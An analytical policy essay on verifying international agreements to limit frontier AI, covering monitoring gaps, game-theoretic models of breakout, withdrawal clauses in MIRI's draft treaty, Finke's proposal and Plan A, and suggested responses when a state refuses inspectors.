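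More detailed power readings might reveal some differences between these tasks. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use them to classify the work reliably if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive them. An operator could mix several jobs together or add useless calculations to make one job resemble another. Scher and Thiergart think classification might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what each type of job looks like. But a state that had stopped cooperating would be unlikely to grant that access.

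Satellites would be more useful if a data centre had shut down completely. A ten-megawatt data centre has to release about ten megawatts of heat when running at full power, so if the cooling equipment stayed cold for the whole gap, the chips were probably idle. Satellites could not show what a busy data centre was doing, however often they passed over it.

### Research on a few chips

Research is even harder to observe than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

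Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, and some important methods show their full benefit only at scale. A secret research programme would therefore eventually need more chips to reach the frontier, and using them would make it easier to detect.

After a gap, inspectors could interview researchers and search their files, since people who do difficult research usually write down what they tried. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also test a state's models for capability gains that its declared work does not explain. These methods might reveal prohibited research, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that none had taken place. As AI systems take over more of the research, there may also be fewer people to interview.

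Research done during a monitoring gap could weaken the cap for years. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1×10^23, which 1,000 chips could provide in a little over three days. A secret programme would probably progress more slowly, because the trend reflects the work of a whole industry whose members learn from one another. But inspectors would not know how much more slowly, or therefore how far to lower the cap.

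### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

A monitoring gap of the same length may also become more dangerous the longer an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one starting six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader must detect this and resume its own development before the follower catches up.

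A follower that broke out at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Gan assumes that the follower makes most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's methods and has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer. A follower that broke out later would start from the same capability but with more chips, so it would catch up faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Detection rate needed per month |
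|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from comparing the value of cheating with the value of complying. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out without a timely response, and 1.0 if both race. A follower caught in time also gets 1.0. If the chance of detection in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which equals the 2.5 from complying when p is about 32 per cent. The inspectors need at least that chance of detecting a breakout within the response window. If the window is shorter, they need a higher detection rate each month.

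Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will accept a cost above 1.5 points, because cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing. Gan sets the cost at 27 points multiplied by the monthly detection rate, so the countries will accept a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months (the critical window) to reach the 32 per cent chance of detection. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that both countries would rather race than bear the cost of enough monitoring.

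The direction of this result is more reliable than the date, which moves a lot when Gan changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
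| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan acknowledges that the values behind the points are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The main example also fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the limit can fall to month 12.4.

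The most questionable assumption may be that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes its frozen systems. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the final level of capability first. The time it takes the follower to overtake the leader therefore matters most if even a temporary lead would be valuable, for example in a military crisis.

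The model's standard for monitoring is also low. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what the countries would pay for.

Gan does not model a state that openly shuts inspectors out. But if nobody could detect a breakout during its first three months, inspectors would have only the rest of the window to catch it. That would have the same effect as restarting three months late, which on Gan's figures would bring the limit forward to about month 7. In practice, unlike a secret breakout, the refusal would itself be a warning. The leader could restart immediately, but if the refusing state was still keeping to the pause, that would end the pause for no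 reason.

### Stored-up compute and methods

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, makes a similar argument about Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause advances in AI software while continuing to build data centres. Forethought worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next. A long pause would leave far more chips available to drive such an explosion.

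Forethought expects compute under the plan to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These figures depend heavily on the estimate of five. In Gan's model, ten times the compute speeds up research only about 3.2 times. On that assumption, the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. Either way, it could begin and end within a three-month monitoring gap.

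Banned algorithms would also accumulate during the pause. Under Plan A, companies could keep researching new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once, even if it had done no secret research.

The AI Futures Project was aware of the problem and proposed a deterrent. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. A state that broke the agreement would lose its data centres before it could benefit.

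Forethought doubts that this would work. Even a few days' delay in detecting the violation or destroying the data centres could be too long, and the cheating state could copy its models and methods elsewhere first. The other side might also hold back because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Plan A would expose chip factories and robots to destruction too, so carrying out the threat could destroy most of both economies. The threat is therefore least believable late in the pause, when the stored-up compute is most dangerous.

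Forethought's alternative is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This would store up less compute, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. Improving AI by adding compute may also be safer, because developers could use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall. It leans towards letting software improve first because governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies had already bought.

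Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, partly to stop better methods from undermining the cap. Their draft still lets existing chips run permitted models, and they accept that this could leave little time to stop a state that broke out. If states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips for their benefits and rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. That choice is reasonable while inspectors have access, but a host state that stops cooperating removes much of the verification the plan depends on.

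How much the stored-up compute matters also depends on what would happen without a pause. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, making it faster adds little risk. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the pause could create the danger it was meant to avoid. Forethought makes both points and still has some sympathy for Plan A.

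### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create a shortage the way removing uranium cylinders from a store does. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This would provide a form of continuity of knowledge that re-baselining could not restore after a gap. Inspectors could confirm that the original weights were still there, but not that nobody had copied them. Counting the chips would still help, because running many copies of a large model takes many chips, but it would help less with smaller models that can run on ordinary computers.

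Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, such as the uranium that led the IAEA to investigate Iranian activities from before 2004. The heat from a training run soon disperses, and the chips can then be used for something else. The remaining evidence is mostly digital, and the host state can delete it. Electricity bills may survive, but they show only that the chips were in use.

After inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuges, they could still measure the declared uranium the machines needed. AI training has no equivalent material. It needs electricity, which has many other uses, and data, which a state can copy as easily as it can copy a model.

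The IAEA estimates that a state with highly enriched uranium still needs at least a week to turn it into weapon components. A state could start using a new AI model the day training finished, including for research on the next model. If inspectors returned a week later, the state could hide the new model and let them test only the others.

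## How an AI agreement could plan for withdrawal

Iran and Russia could both have left their agreements lawfully. New START let a party withdraw on three months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause. Neither state withdrew, probably because it lost less by staying in and stopping the checks. An AI agreement would therefore need terms for a state that leaves and for one that stays but shuts inspectors out. Three recent proposals cover withdrawal in some detail but cover blocked inspections much less.

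### Handing over the chips before leaving

The strictest exit terms are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty has no end date. Article XV lets a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same ground as in New START, but the party must give 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

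During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Under supervision, it must either send its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. The rule covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

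A state that left would still face what the draft calls Protective Actions. Article XII lets any party sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. The party that acts must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

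These terms address the danger that a state will join, acquire chips and a chip industry as a member in good standing, and then leave with them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for such terms, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that has decided to race would have little reason to spend a year exporting its chips before leaving, so the clause depends heavily on the threat of force.

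### Why Finke recommends four months

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

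Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which the NATO states and China have joined the agreement. A state outside it, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free to respond before that state catches up. According to the Epoch AI figures that Finke uses, the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12.

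With four months' notice, a member that gave notice as soon as an outsider started building would be free of the agreement just as the outsider finished, if the outsider built as fast as possible. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could train for eight months before the member was free. Finke notes that four months would be too short or too long if build times changed, and that members could plan differently if they could monitor outsiders' chips. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

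Finke keeps the notice period short to help the state that leaves, while the 12 months in the MIRI draft protect the states that remain. Under the MIRI draft, leaving would not help a member respond to an outsider, because it would have to give up its chips. Members would instead use Protective Actions against the outsider. Finke, by contrast, assumes that members have no reliable way to shut down one another's data centres and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

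If the departing state is the danger, the value of any notice depends on what that state does during the notice period. The other states gain four months on top of their response window if it keeps to the limits until the notice ends, but they gain nothing if it starts racing on the day it gives notice.

### Plan A's destroyable data centres

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan's exit terms rely mostly on physical measures. If the deal collapses, the parties are supposed to destroy the data centres they built under it, returning them to roughly the position they were in before the deal.

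Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, explained two ways of doing this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He would combine the coded messages that keep chips running with building new American data centres in, say, Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If either side seized the other's buildings, Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips first. He thinks such a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

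Chips made before the deal would survive. Forethought calculates that destroying the rest in 2040 would cut China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would lose much more than America by carrying out the threat, so America would have reason to doubt that China would do it.

Siting data centres abroad could also be useful even if nobody ever destroyed one, because a different state would host the inspectors. Inspectors visiting an American data centre in Mongolia would need Mongolia's consent, so Washington could not keep them out by refusing visas or closing a gate. But the agreement would depend on Mongolia too. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats such countries as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo accepts that hosts would gain power over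 the data centres, and thinks this is why some would volunteer.

### What a refusal of access would trigger

A member of one of these agreements could admit inspectors to some sites, close others and keep the camera recordings to itself, as Iran did in February 2021. Or it could close every site while promising to respect the limits, as Russia did in August 2022. No withdrawal clause would apply in either case, because the state would not have given notice.

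| Proposal | What a refusal would trigger | Earliest timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A demand for an explanation, then possibly an inspection or an order to switch off the chips | 5 days for the explanation; access within 24 hours of a Council decision |
| Finke | Nothing specified | None |
| Plan A | Diplomatic pressure, or destruction of the new data centres | Whenever the rival decides |

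The MIRI draft has the most developed procedure. A party that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the state has to open the site within 24 hours. If everyone acted as fast as possible, inspectors could be inside in about six days. By comparison, after Iran turned inspectors away at Karaj in September 2021, it took 80 days to reach a deal on new cameras. After Russia closed its bases to inspectors, 176 days passed before the State Department reported Russia as noncompliant.

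Even in six days, a large data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 21 times the computation that the draft allows for a single training run, on the assumptions used earlier for these chips.

Article VII offers a more direct remedy. If the treaty's technical body cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the state must switch them off, and inspectors or approved instruments must confirm that they stay off. The article sets no deadline for the technical body to reach that judgement. Confirming the shutdown also requires the access that the state has just refused.

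The quickest response in the draft is automatic. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site, so if the inspectors are gone, no new run of that size can lawfully start. New START had no comparable rule, so Russia was as free to load warheads onto missiles after it closed its bases to inspectors as it had been before.

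Either the United States or China could veto every other step in the procedure, because they would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. Either member can also overrule the technical body. If a third state behaved like Iran, both would have to agree on a response. China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and under a consensus rule that vote alone would have blocked the referral. If China or the United States behaved like Russia, it could block both the inspection of its own site and the order to switch off its own chips. The other member could then only make complaints, use its own intelligence and take Protective Actions, which need no prior vote.

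It is unclear whether a refusal would justify Protective Actions. Article XII requires credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of certain articles. Those articles include the one on monitoring data centres but not the one on challenge inspections, and refusing access to a site is weak evidence of what is happening inside. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite should make negotiators cautious. One is the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it had obstructed inspectors, although by Coe and Vaynman's account Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes two years earlier. Another is the attacks on Iran in June 2025, which ended the IAEA's access to the uranium.

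Finke's proposal would leave the other parties in roughly the same position as the United States under New START. They could complain, withhold something in return and wait for the agreement to expire. A fixed term at least limits the wait, but reputational damage is a weak penalty for a state already at war and under sanctions, as Russia was.

Under Plan A, companies would publish their research logs continuously, so the other side would notice a refusal the same day. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits. He also lists the loss of transparency as one way the deal might break down. It is much less clear what would happen next, because he wants destruction to be a last resort and would leave smaller disputes to tariffs and ordinary diplomacy.

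Iran and Russia both withdrew cooperation in stages. At each stage, a rival under Plan A would probably have decided that the latest loss of cooperation was not worth sacrificing its own new data centres over. The plan is better suited to handling a sudden dash for superintelligence than a gradual loss of monitoring over several years.

All three proposals also penalize leaving more heavily than refusing inspections, at least at first. Under the MIRI draft, a state that gives notice of withdrawal has to surrender its chips, while a state that turns inspectors away first receives a request for clarification. Russia suspended New START rather than leave it, even though leaving would have been easy. A harsher exit clause would make suspension even more attractive, unless a long refusal had the same consequences as leaving.

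### Suspended monitoring as a defined status

An agreement could define what happens when monitoring stops, instead of leaving the parties to argue about it afterwards, as the United States and Russia did over New START. A suspension clause could list the acceptable reasons for suspending inspections, require the state to name each site affected, and set a maximum length for the suspension. It could also keep the limits and the ban on hiding from satellites in force during that time.

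For AI, the most important condition would be that the chips at a closed site are switched off. Russia's exemption clause had no such condition, and one would have made little sense for missiles. Chips that are off cannot train a model, so there would be no computation for inspectors to miss during the closure, and they could count the chips later. A state with a real emergency might accept switching off one site for ten days. It would be far less willing to switch off every site, because its hospitals, banks and companies would lose the AI services those chips provide.

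The main drawback of the shutdown clause is the loss of service. The clause would also give states a lawful way to refuse inspections, which they might use repeatedly. Its weak point is that a shutdown is hard to verify at small sites. Outsiders could check whether a large data centre had shut down by measuring its heat, but this probably wouldn't work for a site with 1,000 chips.

An AI agreement needs a separate rule for war. Finke points out that a party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons cannot complete its withdrawal while it is in an armed conflict. That keeps its legal duties in force, but it does not give inspectors safe access to sites in a war zone. An AI agreement could require the affected data centres to shut down until inspectors can return safely. A government fighting for survival might ignore this requirement, especially if its army used the chips.

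### Pauses that expire

The open-ended pause in New START inspections shows why an agreed halt should have an end date. Another article of the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change certain limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A pause in inspections could work the same way, with the terms for restarting settled at the outset.

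Negotiators would have to meet every month during a long emergency, and inspectors might have to travel before conditions were comfortable. The bigger problem is that an expiry date restores only the right to inspect, as the United States found in 2022. The expiry would need a practical consequence, such as a rule that chips stay off from that date until inspectors arrive.

Inspectors' travel also deserves more attention than it usually gets. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large chip cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. That would work in normal times, but such flights can stop, as they did after the invasion of Ukraine. The parties could name alternative routes in advance and get overflight permission from the countries along them.

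### Workload records outside the host state

Iran's sealed footage stayed in Iran, which could withhold or destroy it. An AI agreement could require data centres to deposit encrypted copies of their workload records in a third country at short intervals. If the host state shut inspectors out for longer than an agreed number of days, the inspectorate could open the copies without its permission. The host would have to hand over its part of the key with each deposit, because inspectors who still needed its help to decrypt the records would be in the same position as the IAEA was in 2021.

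The MIRI draft rules this out for training sites. Article IV forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, to protect private data and trade secrets. That concern is reasonable, because an archive of training code and methods would be a major target for theft, and a leak would spread the techniques that the agreement restricts. Depositing only hashes would be safer, but the host would still hold the originals. As a compromise, job descriptions, chip-hours and power readings could be stored abroad, while code and model weights stay in the host country.

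Even a complete archive would have no record of what the host state did after it cut the connection. It could show whether the host had been complying until then, which would help the other states interpret its refusal.

### Remote monitoring as a fallback

Instruments outside the chips can measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic and send the readings abroad. They would help most when inspectors cannot travel, as in a pandemic. When Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, it blamed problems with flights and visas. A state whose only problem is travel loses little by leaving the instruments connected, so disconnecting them would make that explanation harder to believe.

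The cost of verification looks modest. 80,000 Hours summarises Plan A's estimate as a few billion dollars for the first equipment and perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. Making verification secure is harder. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass remote monitoring with current technology, so they want inspectors on site continuously until something better exists. On-chip locks would let other parties disable chips without entering the site, but dependable versions may be two to five years away.

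A host state can also unplug any instrument, but one cheap precaution would keep working for a while afterwards. Inspectors could require slow network cables in data centres that only serve customers, because training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does. A state that expelled the inspectors would then have to rewire the building before it could train a large model there. The delay might be short, and new training methods could make it shorter, but it would start as soon as the inspectors left, without anyone having to act.

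### Limits on the use of inspection data

By late 2026 Iran could plausibly argue that inspections might help its enemies choose targets. The MIRI draft would give a smaller state in Iran's position more reason to worry, because the state would be sending a detailed description of its data centres to two powers, the United States and China, that reserve the right to bomb them. Under the draft, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give both powers everything it receives, unfiltered. One stated purpose of concentrating chips in declared sites is to make them easier to disable.

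An agreement could instead adopt Coe and Vaynman's idea of an inspectorate that reports only whether a state complies. It could forbid parties from using inspection data to plan attacks, and exclude guard routines, power connections and air defences from what inspectors record. Large data centres are visible from space, so excluding these details could not hide their locations, but it could still protect the information an attacker would most want after finding one.

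Washington and Beijing would each have to trust an inspectorate's verdict on the other without seeing the evidence, and they would probably refuse. The ban on using inspection data for strikes would also be nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody could prove where a military planner had learned something. It also fits badly with Protective Actions, because a party cannot easily promise never to use the data for a strike while the treaty allows it to strike when the data look bad enough.

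### Replies agreed in advance

Western governments took months to decide how to respond to each refusal by Iran or Russia. An AI agreement could set out the first few responses in advance and begin them when an observable event occurs, such as a guard turning inspectors away. The times below are illustrative and assume a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP.

| Time without access | Reply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
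| Immediately | Permission for new large training runs lapses | Nobody; it follows from the inspectors' absence |
| 24 hours | The state must switch off the affected chips | Automatic |
| 7 days | Other parties stop delivering chips and chipmaking equipment | Automatic unless the parties vote to wait |
| 30 days | The refusal counts as notice of withdrawal | Automatic unless the parties vote to wait |
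| At any time, on evidence of a prohibited run | Wider sanctions or force | Governments |

With the vote in the third and fourth rows, the refusing state would need the others' agreement to stop the reply, whereas under the MIRI draft it could block the reply alone. The JCPOA's snapback mechanism similarly let the European parties restore UN sanctions over Russian and Chinese opposition. But it did not reopen any Iranian site, so a reply that avoids a veto may still fail to restore access.

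The list leaves out withholding one's own data, which the United States did in response to Russia. In an AI agreement, if one side closed its sites to inspectors and the other did the same in return, neither could check the other when each already feared that the other was racing. Stopping chip deliveries avoids this problem. It would hurt most states gradually, because AI chips last only a few years and few countries can make them. It would hurt China less, because China has its own chip industry.

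A fixed schedule gives governments less flexibility. They might have to penalise a state during promising talks, or for a refusal that they privately considered justified. The schedule is also weakest at the 24-hour step, because that step depends on the compliance of a state that has just broken a rule.

### Re-baselining

The IAEA had to work out how to rebuild its knowledge of Iran's programme while Iran was still refusing access. An AI agreement could set out a procedure for this from the start. The MIRI draft contains much of what the procedure would need. Each state has to find and declare its large chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, including their locations, serial numbers and connections. It must then update this register at least every 90 days. After a gap in access, inspectors could check the chips against the last register, starting with the largest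 sites.

The dispute over Karaj showed that the order of the steps matters, so inspectors should install their instruments before the state turns the chips back on. The state would also hand over its workload logs, electricity bills and purchase records for the gap in monitoring, and submit its models for testing.

Some chip-hours would remain unexplained, and the agreement could specify in advance how to treat them. It might presume that the state had used them for training, and count every 694,000 unexplained H100-hours as one training run at the cap. Beyond a certain number of these runs, the state would have to move chips abroad or accept permanent inspectors at more sites. This presumption would give states a strong reason to keep good records during a refusal, but it would also punish honest states for broken equipment.

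An honest declaration might still be incomplete, because a state may not know everything it has. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to locate all the chips in China. No procedure would find a copied model or a researcher's new idea. The other parties might have to accept that the state returned with more capability than it had when it left, and tighten the limits for everyone.

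### Would states accept such terms?

Harsh exit terms could discourage states from joining. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state with too little freedom inside an agreement is more likely to violate it. The MIRI draft tries to overcome states' reluctance to join by making membership the only way to obtain AI chips. That may be enough for a country with no chip industry, which would be denied the same chips whether it stayed out or joined and later left. No agreement would work without the United States and China, but they would give up far more by joining.

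The two positions are closer than their notice periods suggest. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because an outsider might catch up. Without that risk, he would recommend no withdrawal clause, which is formally stricter than requiring 12 months' notice. Experience with New START also suggests that a state may suspend cooperation even when it could easily withdraw. Negotiators might do better to make withdrawal somewhat easier while making it considerably harder for a state to stay in the agreement and refuse to cooperate.

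Automatic penalties could instead escalate a minor dispute before anyone can stop it. Iran responded to the Board's June 2022 censure within a day. Forethought takes automation furthest, suggesting that highly reliable AI systems could eventually bomb a violator's data centres without human approval, because governments might hesitate to wreck their own economies. That would make the threat more believable, but a sensor fault or a forged signal could then start a war. It seems wiser to automate only steps that the parties can reverse the next day, such as suspending permission to train, and to let people decide whether to use force after checking what happened.

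Plan A has the reverse problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that it is only half a deal because it explains how to make compute visible and destroyable but contains no decision procedures. Kokotajlo's account in the interview partly supports this. If a Chinese company began research that alarmed Washington, China's regulator would rule on it first, and if the Americans disagreed, the two governments would argue and bargain. He worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous.

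Without a written procedure for refusals of access, the parties would not know how many hours of missing logs counted as a breach, or whether closing one site was as serious as closing ten. Bargaining may still be realistic between great powers, and a written procedure would not force either to obey. A third major AI power would further complicate the decision about how to respond. Forethought notes that if Europe had to place some data centres within America's reach and others within China's, neither country could destroy all of them alone.

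### The US-China dialogue

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As announced, these arrangements provide only for talks, with no limits on training and no inspections that either side could refuse.

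The incident channel resembles a hotline between the two governments, one of the first steps that Scher and colleagues recommend. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and move to binding limits later, because they see no political will yet for their full treaty. Plan A puts the chance of its proposal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

The two governments could use the channel to test some of these provisions before they have a treaty. They could agree on how quickly each must answer a question about an incident, what it must explain if it cannot answer, and when the other may raise the matter with their leaders. They could also use each meeting to set the date of the next, and agree on a rule for what happens if one side does not attend. New START's commission had a deadline for meeting but no agreed consequence for missing it.
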